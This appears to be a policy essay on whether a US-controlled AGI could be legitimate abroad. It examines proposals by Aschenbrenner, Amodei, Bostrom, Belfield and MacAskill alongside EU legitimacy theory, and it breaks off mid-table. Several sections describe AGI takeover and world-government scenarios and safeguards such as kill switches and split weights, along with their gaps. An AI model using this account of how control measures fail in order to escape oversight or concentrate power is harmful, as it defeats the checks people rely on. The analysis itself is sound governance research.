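# Output legitimacy and the benevolent-hegemon defense of a US-controlled AGI

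## The argument and its terms

The benevolent-hegemon defense holds that people outside the United States could rightly accept a US-controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which they have no say, because it would protect them and make them richer. AGI here means AI able to do essentially all economically useful work at least as well as people. The defense applies only if the protection and wealth arrive and continue.

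US control of AGI raises a question of legitimacy that exports like airliners and cancer drugs hardly raise, because AGI might carry power over other countries. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the extreme case. If the builders can make their system do what they intend, the project's own governing board decides by default whose instructions it follows. If the AGI then speeds up AI research so much that far more capable systems follow quickly (an "intelligence explosion"), the project may pull so far ahead that no state can resist it. It could raise an army, disarm its rivals and stop anyone else from building a similar system, which would make it a world government in fact if not in name. Forethought marks this scenario as speculative. Its likelihood depends on how fast the explosion runs,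 how long it lasts and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. The question of legitimacy still arises for those who doubt the scenario, but with less at stake. US control of AGI needs legitimacy roughly in proportion to the power that AGI brings, and a company that only sells software needs no right to rule.

### Two forms of US control

AGI is US-controlled if people in the United States decide how it is developed and used. The government could run the project itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes such a "US National Project", in which the government races to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. They take the outline from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold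 Aschenbrenner and from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, but they consider the plan unacceptably dangerous.

Alternatively, private firms could build AGI while the government approves or refuses their customers. Washington's handling of frontier models (the most capable of their day) already resembled this in 2026. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that the administration had begun to choose which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official told it that the government gives no approvals for private releases. However, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners,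 and that OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default. By September, the White House also wanted to review new American models before the British government's testing body examined them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

A private AGI project may end up under government control. Forethought expects that a government would step in once a private project came close to AGI, and that it would do so hastily and without involving other countries. The difference between private and government control still matters somewhat to foreigners, because a firm wants their money, which gives them a little influence that they would lack over a government laboratory.

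### Legitimacy

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) distinguishes normative from sociological legitimacy. Normative legitimacy is the right to hold and use power, whatever anyone thinks of it. Sociological legitimacy is the belief, among those whom a power affects, that it has that right. Either can exist without the other. Buchanan and Keohane imagine a democracy that is waging an unjust war and opposes an international body that exists to restrain such wars. Its opposition doesn't weaken the body's right to act. A ruler who steals an election and owns every newspaper may convince the whole country that he won fairly, and he then has sociological legitimacy but no right to his office. An AGI good at persuasion could in principle produce the same effect, which is a reason to be cautious about treating opinion polls as evidence of its right to power.

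The defense makes a normative claim, which usefulness alone cannot establish. Buchanan and Keohane point out that one can gain from an institution and still sensibly ask whether it is legitimate. On their account, legitimacy adds a content-independent reason to go along with a decision, or at least not to obstruct it, meaning a reason that does not depend on liking the decision. Someone who has agreed to a club's rules has such a reason. A Brazilian hospital that diagnoses patients with an American AGI has good reason to be pleased with it. For US control to be legitimate, Brazilians would also need some reason to put up with it when the US government makes a decision they dislike.

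Scholars of the European Union usually look for such a reason in three places. Input legitimacy comes from the participation of the people a power governs, as when voters elect a parliament and can later remove it. Output legitimacy comes from results that serve those people, as when an unelected central bank keeps prices stable. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, matches these to government by the people and government for the people, and adds throughput legitimacy, which comes from how open, accountable and accessible officials' decision-making is. The White House's framework for reviewing frontier models lacked throughput legitimacy in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the framework was still secret then and that the only companies that had read it were large ones.

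An institution can also be accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the World Bank, which for most of its history was very accountable to its largest donors and much less so to the people who lived under its rules. The voluntary accord on AI safety between the White House and six American companies is open to the same complaint. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up an independent board committee and an internal monitoring team, and to hire an outside auditor. These may be good controls, but they give a government in Berlin or Nairobi no way to hold anyone to account.

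Many writers assume that input and output can offset each other, so that good policy makes up for limited participation. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, trace this idea to the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. They add that throughput works differently, because fair procedure cannot make up for bad results, but bad procedure can cast doubt on good ones. The benevolent-hegemon defense is the extreme case of offsetting input with output, since foreigners have no input and legitimacy depends entirely on results.

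In *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest*, Steffek (2015) judges output legitimacy by whether results serve the public interest, and rejects the common habit of equating it with efficiency. Serving the public interest requires an institution that can check powerful factions, protect human rights and base its decisions on good information. Steffek also warns of technocratic paternalism, in which officials act on the interests they assume people have and never face the interests people voice. A US-controlled AGI would be unusually exposed to this error, since its controllers would have to guess the interests of people who live and vote in other countries.

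### Hegemons and the goods they supply

A hegemon is a state powerful enough to set and uphold the rules of an international order, as the United States did across much of the world after 1945. Hegemonic stability theory, which goes back to the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's work on the depression of the 1930s, holds that an open, stable international economy needs one dominant state to sustain it. The defense draws on this theory for the idea that a hegemon can benefit others by paying for things that everybody uses.

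Some of those things are public goods. A public good is one that nobody can withhold from anyone and that one person's use does not reduce. The eradication of smallpox, for example, protects people even in countries that contributed nothing to it. A good is excludable if its holder can refuse it to others. Access to an AI model is excludable. In June 2026, a US export ban required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

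An AGI that stopped a pandemic would protect everyone, including people the US government disliked. But benefit sharing, which means giving other countries access, money, technology or equity from advanced AI, consists almost entirely of excludable goods, which the giver can stop providing. So the more of the promised benefit comes from benefit sharing, the more the benevolent-hegemon defense depends on the US continuing to share.

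### The four premises

No single author defends the whole argument in the words below. It joins pieces of several proposals for a US-led AGI to the older theory of hegemons and of legitimacy through results. In its strongest form it runs:

1. Results can confer legitimacy. A power that reliably serves the people it affects can gain the right to hold that power, even though they never chose it.
2. The United States would deliver such results. It would protect other countries from attack and from the misuse of AI, and it would share the wealth that AGI creates.
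3. The United States would go on delivering when it no longer had to, once its lead had freed it from any need for foreign goodwill.
4. Foreign participation would cost more than it adds. A say for other governments would bring delay, leaks or worse decisions, and these would outweigh whatever that say improved.

Conclusion: US control of AGI would be legitimate abroad because of the security and benefits it delivers, without foreign votes or vetoes.

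Defenders compare US control with the likely alternatives, and much of the argument's appeal comes from that comparison. One alternative is a Chinese-led AGI, which would give the same power to a one-party state whose leaders face no contested elections and no free press at home. Another is a private AGI outside government control. Forethought observes that such a system would by default answer to the chief executive or to the company's governance. It adds that nobody designed company boards to govern political power and that the largest shareholders are probably a small fraction of any society. The third is a multilateral project that never gets past negotiation. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that global democracy is possible in the foreseeable future, because there is no worldwide public to sustain it. Forethought fears that pressing hard for it would make any shared project less likely and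 leave the US government to go alone. A defender can add that someone less scrupulous may build AGI first while the partners bargain.

Buchanan and Keohane also give the best philosophical support for this reasoning. Under comparative benefit, one of their criteria for legitimacy, an institution's legitimacy comes into doubt when a feasible alternative would bring significantly greater benefits, through a bearable transition and without serious injustice. So a flawed arrangement can be legitimate when no better one is feasible. They allow that one might reasonably accept an institution that fails some of their criteria if the alternative is grim enough.

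The defense borrows only part of Buchanan and Keohane's account of legitimacy. They write about bodies that states created by agreement, such as the World Trade Organization, and they presume that such a body is illegitimate unless rights-respecting democracies continue to consent to it. Their exception for cases where the alternatives are grim also requires reason to believe that the institution has the resources and political will to correct its defects. A defender who relies on this exception should therefore argue for a provisional arrangement with a credible way out, rather than permanent American control.

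The list of alternatives is also too short. Barnett and Scher favour an international halt, which they rate as low in risk of war, misuse and loss of control over AI. They rate the risk of misuse as low under a US National Project and high under light-touch private development, since a single project can apply safeguards and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They rate the project as worse than private development on war and on the lasting entrenchment of bad government. These ratings are the judgments of two opponents of the project, not measurements, but they show that whether the project is better than a private race depends on which danger one fears most. Forethought prefers a project run by a coalition of democracies.

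That coalition is the main difficulty for premise 4, because the usual case against participation is a case against giving everyone a vote. Steffek (2014), in *The democratic output legitimacy of international organizations*, warns that some ways of widening participation strengthen powerful states over weak ones and organised industries over everyone else. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern their country; in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, the figure was 31 percent. It also points out that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by about ten. A defender could make the same argument for the United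 States alone, since moving from its roughly 340 million people to all eight billion multiplies the number by about 24. But this calculation ignores how alike the people are. Forethought's separate reason for wanting several governments in charge is that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. To support premise 4, a defender has to show that sharing control with even a handful of democratic middle powers (states with real influence but no frontier AI industry on the US or Chinese scale) has drawbacks that outweigh this safeguard.

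Premise 3 is about time. Before AGI, other countries have some leverage. Forethought mentions threats of war and the withholding of components needed to make advanced chips, and it recommends large benefits and credible reassurances for outsiders partly because frightened states might steal the model or attack the project. Each of these threats gives the United States a motive to be generous early on. A decisive lead would remove most of them, leaving American institutions, habits and good will. Critics call the position of everyone else at that point domination, meaning subjection to a power that can interfere at will, even if it never does. Premise 2 has a more immediate problem. In October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy and gave its purpose as protecting the interests and improving the lives "of all Americans", according to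 LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). Governments normally speak to their own voters, so this proves little about what the United States would do for others. But the sharing in premise 2 has to come from something other than this stated aim.

The cases bear on different premises. Current AGI proposals show how much is promised under premise 2. The European Union and the philosophical debate over unchecked power test premise 1 as a claim about the right to rule, while AIDS relief and survey experiments test whether results at least win approval. The American-led order after 1945 and nuclear protection test premises 2 and 3 over decades. GPS and Intelsat (a satellite network in which member countries had votes) bear mainly on premise 4, and the June 2026 block on foreign access bears on premise 3.

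## What proposals for a US-led AGI offer other countries

The strength of premise 2 depends on what Americans would promise. Since 2024, several writers have described a US-led AGI in enough detail that one can ask of each plan what foreigners would receive, who would decide, and what would happen if the United States broke its promises. None of these plans is official policy, but they are the most developed versions of the bargain.

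### Pledges from a winning alliance

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts, more than he recommends, that the US government will take over AGI. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expects the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort by 2027 or 2028. Close allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would pool talent, chips and industry with the Americans. His model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to develop nuclear weapons together and not to use them on anyone without each other's consent. A wider group, possibly including non-democracies, would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) and a pledge that the United States would not use it offensively against them. In return, these countries would give up building their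 own, make safety commitments and accept limits on uses with military potential. He models this offer on Atoms for Peace, the American offer of civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. Only close allies would have a real say, and only if the consent clause carried over.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes that the US make its offer to China last, once US victory is clear. The US would guarantee China noninterference and a share of the benefits if China accepted nonproliferation and safety rules. He thinks China would agree because it would have no other option.

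The same reasoning suggests that other countries could not hold the United States to the bargain. Aschenbrenner believes a lead of a couple of years could let the leader destroy even a rival's nuclear forces without heavy losses. If so, nobody could force the United States to keep its pledge afterwards, and he proposes no way to do so. He does expect allies to act as a check, and he trusts American courts, laws and military norms, which have long restrained the government's power, but those institutions answer to Americans. The wartime Quebec Agreement on the atomic bomb is not an encouraging precedent either. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that Britain and Canada mainly contributed research and some scientists, and that the Americans kept them out of decisions and denied them the bomb after the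 war.

Aschenbrenner's alliance had not formed by May 2026. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) found that most of the essay's technical forecasts that it examined were holding up, but that laboratories had not merged and democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. Some of the essay's deadlines are in 2027 or 2028.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers the same kind of government project without endorsing it. She wants its leaders to plan the end state from the start, and to find a way to use a decisive advantage without violence and without taking away adversaries' sovereignty. She admits that this may be impossible, in which case she would turn to diplomacy. She also wants Congress to empower a board of technical experts to block the training of new models. The board might be an excellent check, but foreign governments could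 not invoke it.

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposes an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its own chip supply and slowing its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would seek military superiority and offer AI's benefits to a growing circle of countries that support its strategy. Under this plan, even adversaries would eventually do better by accepting these terms than by competing. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, reports that the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, also calls it the entente and that it has been gaining ground in American and allied security circles. Amodei does not specify how the coalition would vote or what a country could do if the benefits stopped. He is hopeful, but not confident, that AI would bring rapid growth to poor countries.

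Amodei's later writing is more explicit about the lead than about sharing the benefits. In January 2025 he argued that export controls on chips could leave only the United States and its allies with the strongest models, perhaps with a lasting advantage. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he still wanted democracies to have AI to resist autocracies, but warned that democratic governments could turn the same tools on their own people. He favoured limited regulation until there is stronger evidence of concrete danger. A foreign government would also worry about how the coalition's leader might treat people who are not its own.

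*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a US-led AGI through to a new world order. In its "slowdown" ending, a small committee of American officials and company insiders controls the leading AI project and slows it down to make the AI trustworthy. The United States and China then make a treaty and jointly design an AI whose overriding purpose, whatever later orders it receives, is to enforce that treaty. Foreign aid and basic incomes end poverty even in developing countries, but governments eventually join a federal world government that carries the United Nations' name and that the United States plainly controls. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that they don't endorse many of the choices in this story. It is still the purest example of a benevolent hegemon in this literature, with superb results and almost no foreign input. The treaty binds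 the United States in its dealings with China, but countries with no superintelligence of their own have to trust American generosity.

### Shares for sale

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes selling foreigners a stake in AGI rather than promising them one. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI and sell shares worldwide to private citizens, pension funds and governments, including governments that Washington regards as rivals. Any one country could hold perhaps up to 20 percent. Shareholders would receive profits and votes. Bostrom thinks the present system already comes fairly close to this, and much of his argument is against nationalisation.

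Americans make up about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so a nationalised project would leave the other 95.8 percent without ownership or influence. Bostrom compares this with worldwide stock ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everybody has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.96 if 4.2 percent of people share everything equally and the rest have nothing, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership. This narrow gap assumes that a nationalised project would give foreigners nothing, which is not what Aschenbrenner proposes. Bostrom adds that taxes on dividends and capital gains would spread some of the money more widely. He concedes that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but argues that they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives.

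Shareholders would not necessarily have much say. Bostrom allows for several classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each in his illustration, and suggests reserving the classes with more votes for citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI, or for key founders. If 1 percent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the other 99 percent carried one, the holders of that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes. He would prefer profits and votes to be widely spread, but the structure does not guarantee this.

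The US government could still overrule the shareholders by blocking a product, restricting its sale abroad or shutting down the development of more advanced models. A Norwegian pension fund could therefore profit from a model that Norwegians are not allowed to use. Other governments could push back by regulating AGI products at home, negotiating, relying on whatever treaties exist, or suing in American courts if the company had a legal duty to benefit the public. As a last resort, they could seize data centres in their own territory.

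Bostrom has thought harder than Aschenbrenner or Amodei about the risk that the United States would break its promises. He suggests writing American commitments into treaties, and placing some data centres and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) abroad, so that confiscation within the United States would not capture everything. He also describes a scheme in which several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to American data centres, which stop working if too few messages arrive. With twelve countries and a minimum of five messages, at least eight countries would have to stay silent to halt the data centres. He relies mainly on political protection, since he expects wealthy and influential shareholders, in the United States and elsewhere, to resist confiscation.

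He also explains why that might fail. AGI companies could make enormous profits while employing few people, and voters might blame them for mass unemployment, so they would be easier to nationalise than weapons manufacturers. The US government would have to agree in advance to limit its own power. And most of these devices protect investors' property, so people who own nothing get little from them.

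### Allies who can object and leave

Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its democratic allies and the large AI companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and their contributions affect how much technology they receive and how soon they get the aircraft. People in member countries could use the joint models over the internet while the weights stay in one place. Alternatively, a licensed company or agency in each country could receive the weights, adapt them and run its own service. He compares this second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under international inspection.

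The US government would make the decisions. Belfield considers several voting systems from existing international bodies and expects Washington to reject them all, because they risk either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, raise objections later and withdraw if unhappy. He thinks this would give them some influence, because the United States would have to keep most members reasonably satisfied to retain their money and resources.

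An ally's threat to withdraw is strongest before the project succeeds. Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States under the protection of American security agencies, so an ally that left after AGI arrived could withhold future contributions but would not take the model with it. An ally with a licensed copy of the weights would be in a much better position, but Belfield leaves open which form of access members would get. He offers less to countries outside the partnership. He makes a moral case for sharing with them, since everyone bears some of the risk of AI, and notes that misuse in poorer countries could threaten rich ones. He leaves to further research the question of what those countries could bargain with.

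### Votes in an "Intelsat for AGI"

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he calls work in progress, the philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought proposes a project in which other governments would have formal votes. His model is Intelsat, the satellite consortium in which countries voted roughly in proportion to their investment. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to the supply of chips. Together they have about 9 percent of the world's population. MacAskill says he is unhappy with such an unrepresentative group but defends it as possibly the only feasible one.

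The project would contract the work out to companies such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have agreed not to train frontier models of their own and have not attacked members. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals could not vote.

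Suppose each point of equity carries a vote, as MacAskill seems to assume when he gives the United States 52 percent of the votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has on its own. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These include which company builds AGI, what limits to put on the AI's goals, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and which countries are in good standing. The rest of the world has only 48 percent of the votes, so it can never pass a major decision against the United States. To pass one itself, the United States needs 14.7 more points and the agreement of five other founders. The eight other founders together hold 15 points, just enough to reach the threshold. If one with an average holding (about 1.9 points) refused, the United States would also need votes from non-founding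 members.

The division of votes changes if some of the equity is non-voting. Companies may buy much of the equity for sale without getting votes. The countries with reserved equity probably would not vote either, because Forethought lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, and those countries are not members.

| Who votes | Equity that votes | US share of votes | What the US still needs for two-thirds |
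|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100 points | 52% | 14.7 points |
| Founders, and countries that bought all 23 points on sale | 90 points | 57.8% | 8 points |
| Founders only | 67 points | 77.6% | Nothing |

The United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself whenever the voting equity totals 78 points or less. If no one votes the reserved equity, that happens when countries have bought no more than 11 of the 23 points on sale. The only restraint on Washington would then be the rule that six founders must agree, which appears in MacAskill's main proposal but not in the draft treaty he appends. The treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. This may be an oversight, but under the treaty's wording the United States could make every decision alone if companies bought most of the equity on sale.

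Countries that stay outside would share the reserved 10 percent, half of it split equally between countries and half by population. Assuming 190 eligible countries with 8.2 billion inhabitants, a country of 50 million people would get an equal share of 0.026 percent (5 percent divided by 190) and a population share of 0.030 percent (5 percent times 50 million over 8.2 billion), or about 0.057 percent in total. For every $1 trillion of profit that the project distributed, the country would receive roughly $570 million, or about $11 a head. The American 52 percent would be worth about $1,500 a head, though the United States would have paid for its shares. For the outsiders' dividend to reach a dollar a day per person, the project would need to distribute around $32 trillion a year, roughly the present output of the American economy. AGI might conceivably bring such sums, but in the early years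 the more valuable part of the package would probably be cheap, restricted access to the models and the right to trade in AI products. Countries in good standing would also get a commitment that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty, while those not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

MacAskill plans for American defection, such as seizing the data centres once AGI exists. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also split the encrypted weights between the nine founders, so that six must agree before anyone can decrypt them. He also wants rules that stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. These measures are a more serious safeguard than a pledge, but they have gaps. American soldiers could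 reach a kill switch in Arizona. Once the founders had unlocked a model to run it there, the machines would contain a usable copy unless special hardware kept it sealed. The draft treaty mentions neither the switches nor the split weights.

The treaty would be interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. This is close to the provisional arrangement that a defense based on Buchanan and Keohane needs. But negotiators could settle the permanent terms after AGI, when the other members would have the least bargaining power and the United States could still block any amendment.

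### The cost of a foreign vote

Forethought lists greater legitimacy among the advantages of a multinational project over a US-only one, along with tighter limits on any one country's power and a better chance of a formal agreement to share benefits. MacAskill's reasoning is mostly about checks on power. Governments that fear each other will demand safeguards before they join. Would-be dictators are also unusual among the leaders of democracies, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to be one than a leader picked at random. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each of nine leaders independently had a 10 percent chance of wanting absolute power, the chance that five or more did would be about 0.09 percent. But the point about the median assumes that members have equal votes. In MacAskill's own project, the American president's representative has a majority alone on ordinary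 decisions, so the median leader doesn't matter.

Belfield argues that an AGI project's legitimacy depends on how widely its process is accepted and its benefits are distributed. He worries that a national project would let one country make decisions that could affect all of humanity. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties and puts the allied project first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile races and resistance to misuse. These rankings are his own judgments, and others could rank the projects differently.

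MacAskill and Belfield both offer support for premise 4. MacAskill worries that a multinational project would be more bureaucratic, and that it might fall behind competitors or make mistakes bad enough for humans to lose control of the AI. He also worries that involving more countries would make secrets harder to keep. Belfield ranks the national project first on security. He says this debate is haunted by Klaus Fuchs, the German-born physicist with British citizenship who passed the Manhattan Project's secrets to the Soviet Union, but adds that several of the other spies were American. He also grants that Washington may not want to share access with anyone.

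Belfield and MacAskill respond by giving foreigners less power. Belfield drops the votes, and MacAskill leaves the United States able to settle most questions quickly and alone. These are large concessions to premise 4. However, the premise is that foreign participation does more harm than good, and neither believes this of the limited participation he proposes. Belfield argues that having to explain decisions to allies would improve them, since secrecy fed American panics during the Cold War about bombers and missiles that the Soviets did not have. He would limit leaks by having American agencies run security. Experience can't settle the matter, because no AGI project has been run under nine governments, and the F-35, which Belfield himself uses as a comparison, is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

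### What allies could withhold

The United States might accept partners because it needs them. American companies design the leading AI chips, but as Belfield describes, companies in allied countries dominate the next steps. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips with equipment from the Dutch company ASML, and Japanese and South Korean firms are also important. Britain and Canada have AI researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of energy. Belfield thinks allies would much prefer to join an American project, but could withhold these resources and build something together if Washington shut them out. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has since set out a plan for joint development.

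Forethought adds harsher ways to put pressure on the United States. Besides withholding chips or chipmaking machines, countries could threaten to supply China instead, ban their citizens from working on American AI, or close their markets to it. MacAskill recommends that a small group of democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington, which would give them more influence during the negotiations and afterward. He thinks the threats would not need to be very credible, since his plan would require little of the United States.

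There are good reasons to doubt that allies would carry out such threats. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for protection against China, and Belfield thinks they probably could not replace that protection themselves or get it from Britain or France. MacAskill acknowledges that many of the threats look unlikely today. They become plausible if governments expect an intelligence explosion and fear losing everything, but he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. In that case, sharing the cost would matter more to them than any threat. His plan does not include Taiwan, which has the most important factories, as a founder, because he wants to keep open the possibility of China joining.

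This leverage would fade once AGI helped the Americans replace what allies supply, so allies would have to turn it into lasting rights before then. MacAskill's kill switches and split weights are attempts to do this.

### Sharing as strategy

Most of these authors recommend generosity partly because it is useful. Forethought similarly treats benefits for outsiders as protection against theft and confrontation. MacAskill adds in brackets that sharing is also fairer and would improve people's lives. Situational Awareness predicts that sharing peaceful benefits would weaken the incentive for arms races. Bostrom hopes foreign shareholders would be slightly less keen to race or commit sabotage, but he admits that the profits and votes his plan offers America's rivals would not currently persuade them to give up their own projects.

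If they are right, premise 2 doesn't require unusual kindness, since Washington would share out of self-interest. Premise 3 is harder to support this way, because the self-interest would fade along with the threat. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, rejects the idea that superintelligence will inevitably become a weapon that makes its country of origin untouchable, and recommends sharing the benefits and even some power over the most capable systems. On that view, the United States would keep needing partners, so it would have a lasting reason to share.

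The main criticism of benefit sharing is that it makes dependence permanent. To be in good standing, a country has to stop training frontier models, the one thing that would let it manage without the American-led project. In exchange it gets access that the project can restrict, and it has no part in the vote that decides its standing. A country that relied on the models for its hospitals and tax system would find it hard to object to anything the project did. As a selling point, MacAskill tells American readers that his plan would entrench their country's dominance through a monopoly it largely controls. Bostrom thinks rival states might build their own AI even if they owned much of the American company, and he finds their concern about technological dependence understandable.

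Defenders have two good replies. The first is that most countries, such as Ghana, would lose very little by giving up the option to train a frontier model, because they were never going to train one. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a single training run could cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, which is more than most governments and nearly all companies can afford. The second is that if AGI produces extreme wealth, giving away a tiny share of it would be enough to benefit everyone. Bostrom imagines someone who ends up with 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1 percent, which would provide ten solar systems for every living person. More modestly, a vastly richer America could fund a similar worldwide handout by spending a fraction of 1 percent of its output on foreign aid. Bostrom doesn't rely on this argument, since the wealth may not arrive, states and donors may behave differently,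 and many people also care about their position relative to others.

The sacrifice is much greater for middle powers such as France, South Korea or Canada. Together they might be able to build a frontier model, or at least threaten to, and that threat is part of why Washington is willing to bargain with them. They would give up that leverage at the start but get most of the benefits later.

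## The European Union and the limits of legitimacy by results

None of the plans for a US-led AGI gives most foreigners votes that could outweigh Washington's, so they all rely on premise 1, the claim that results can confer legitimacy. The longest-running scholarly debate about that claim concerns the European Union. EU law overrides national law, and the European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for every country that uses the euro. Yet Europeans cannot vote out the people who run the EU the way Danes or Spaniards can vote out a government. National governments nominate the members of the European Commission, the executive that proposes nearly all EU laws. Citizens elect the European Parliament, but turnout fell at every election from 1979 to 2014, and national parties tend to treat these elections as a verdict on the government at home. Anyone who thought the EU had a right to rule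 therefore had to justify it by something other than elections.

Scharpf (1999), the political scientist behind the idea of output legitimacy, argued in *Governing in Europe* that legal and economic integration was weakening national governments' ability to solve problems, and with it their democratic legitimacy. European institutions, he argued, did not fully make up the loss. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, gives the example of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. Its interest rates could put French people out of work, although French voters had never approved its decisions and would not have done so. A European body might solve such problems, but it would need its own justification. Under a US-controlled AGI, most of the world would, like the French, be affected by decisions they had not approved.

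### What results can justify

People need no special reason to accept a rule that suits them, but the more a rule hurts them, the better the reason they need. *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity* (Scharpf, 2012) therefore treats legitimacy as something that must match the sacrifice a rule demands. For example, an institution may have enough legitimacy to regulate cheese labels but too little to cut pensions.

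Results can give people a reason to accept an authority when they share problems that they can't solve alone, through markets or by voluntary cooperation. Their common interests must be broad and lasting enough to justify a joint institution. They also need some sense of belonging together, because otherwise nobody can say whose common interest counts. Scharpf uses a thought experiment from the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who imagined Germany absorbing Denmark and giving the Danes full representation in the German parliament. The Danes would still reject the majority's right to rule them, because the majority would not be Danish. Scharpf concluded that Europeans lacked a common identity strong enough to justify outvoting a minority on anything that mattered greatly to it.

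This gives premise 4 some support, as did Buchanan and Keohane's doubts about global democracy. But the EU responded to this problem by seeking broad agreement among its governments, which gives each of them more influence than a vote would. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, suggests that where all members cannot agree, smaller groups of states should adopt common policies that apply only to themselves. A coalition of democracies building AGI would be such a group, but it would have trouble limiting the effects to its own members, since a powerful AGI would affect people far outside the coalition.

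The other condition is protection against abuse. Scharpf expects governments that claim to serve the people to have institutions that stop officials from serving themselves or their friends, or sacrificing a minority. These include individual rights, independent courts, public criticism and direct or indirect accountability to voters. On this account, a dictator who happened to govern well would lack output legitimacy, because nothing would make the good results dependable.

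Such protection makes it harder to act, because each safeguard adds someone who can block a decision. Scharpf contrasts Britain, where a government with a majority can act quickly, with Germany, where several bodies can stop a reform. Defenders of a US-only project make the same point about foreign vetoes. But Scharpf also denies that strength in either input or output legitimacy can fully make up for a lack of the other, at least in national democracies. The benevolent-hegemon defense depends on good results fully making up for foreigners' lack of input.

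Scharpf also argues in *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats* (2004), a paper on legitimacy beyond the nation state, that results alone can justify only measures that leave somebody better off and nobody worse off, though the gains may be very unequal. A rule about which side of the road to drive on meets this condition, and so does a ban on a subsidy race that harms every country in it. Conscription, welfare payments out of general taxes and most environmental rules don't meet it, because some people lose and get nothing back. A larger total benefit doesn't by itself give the losers a duty to accept their loss. Citizens can choose to make sacrifices for each other, but then the justification comes from their choice, which is a form of input legitimacy.

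### A bargain and an imposition

Scharpf uses a small model of negotiation to show how countries can meet this standard. Three countries face a problem that they can solve only together. The possible policies lie on a line, where 0 means doing nothing. Country A wants policy 1, B wants 3 and C wants 5. Each country's loss is the distance between the policy it wants and the policy it gets. Policy 3 has the smallest total loss, but A would rather do nothing, since 0 is one step from the policy it wants and 3 is two steps away. If the countries adopt policy 3 and B and C each pay A one unit, all three do better than without a deal.

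Letting C impose its favourite policy extends the model to a hegemon:

| Outcome | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation (0) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
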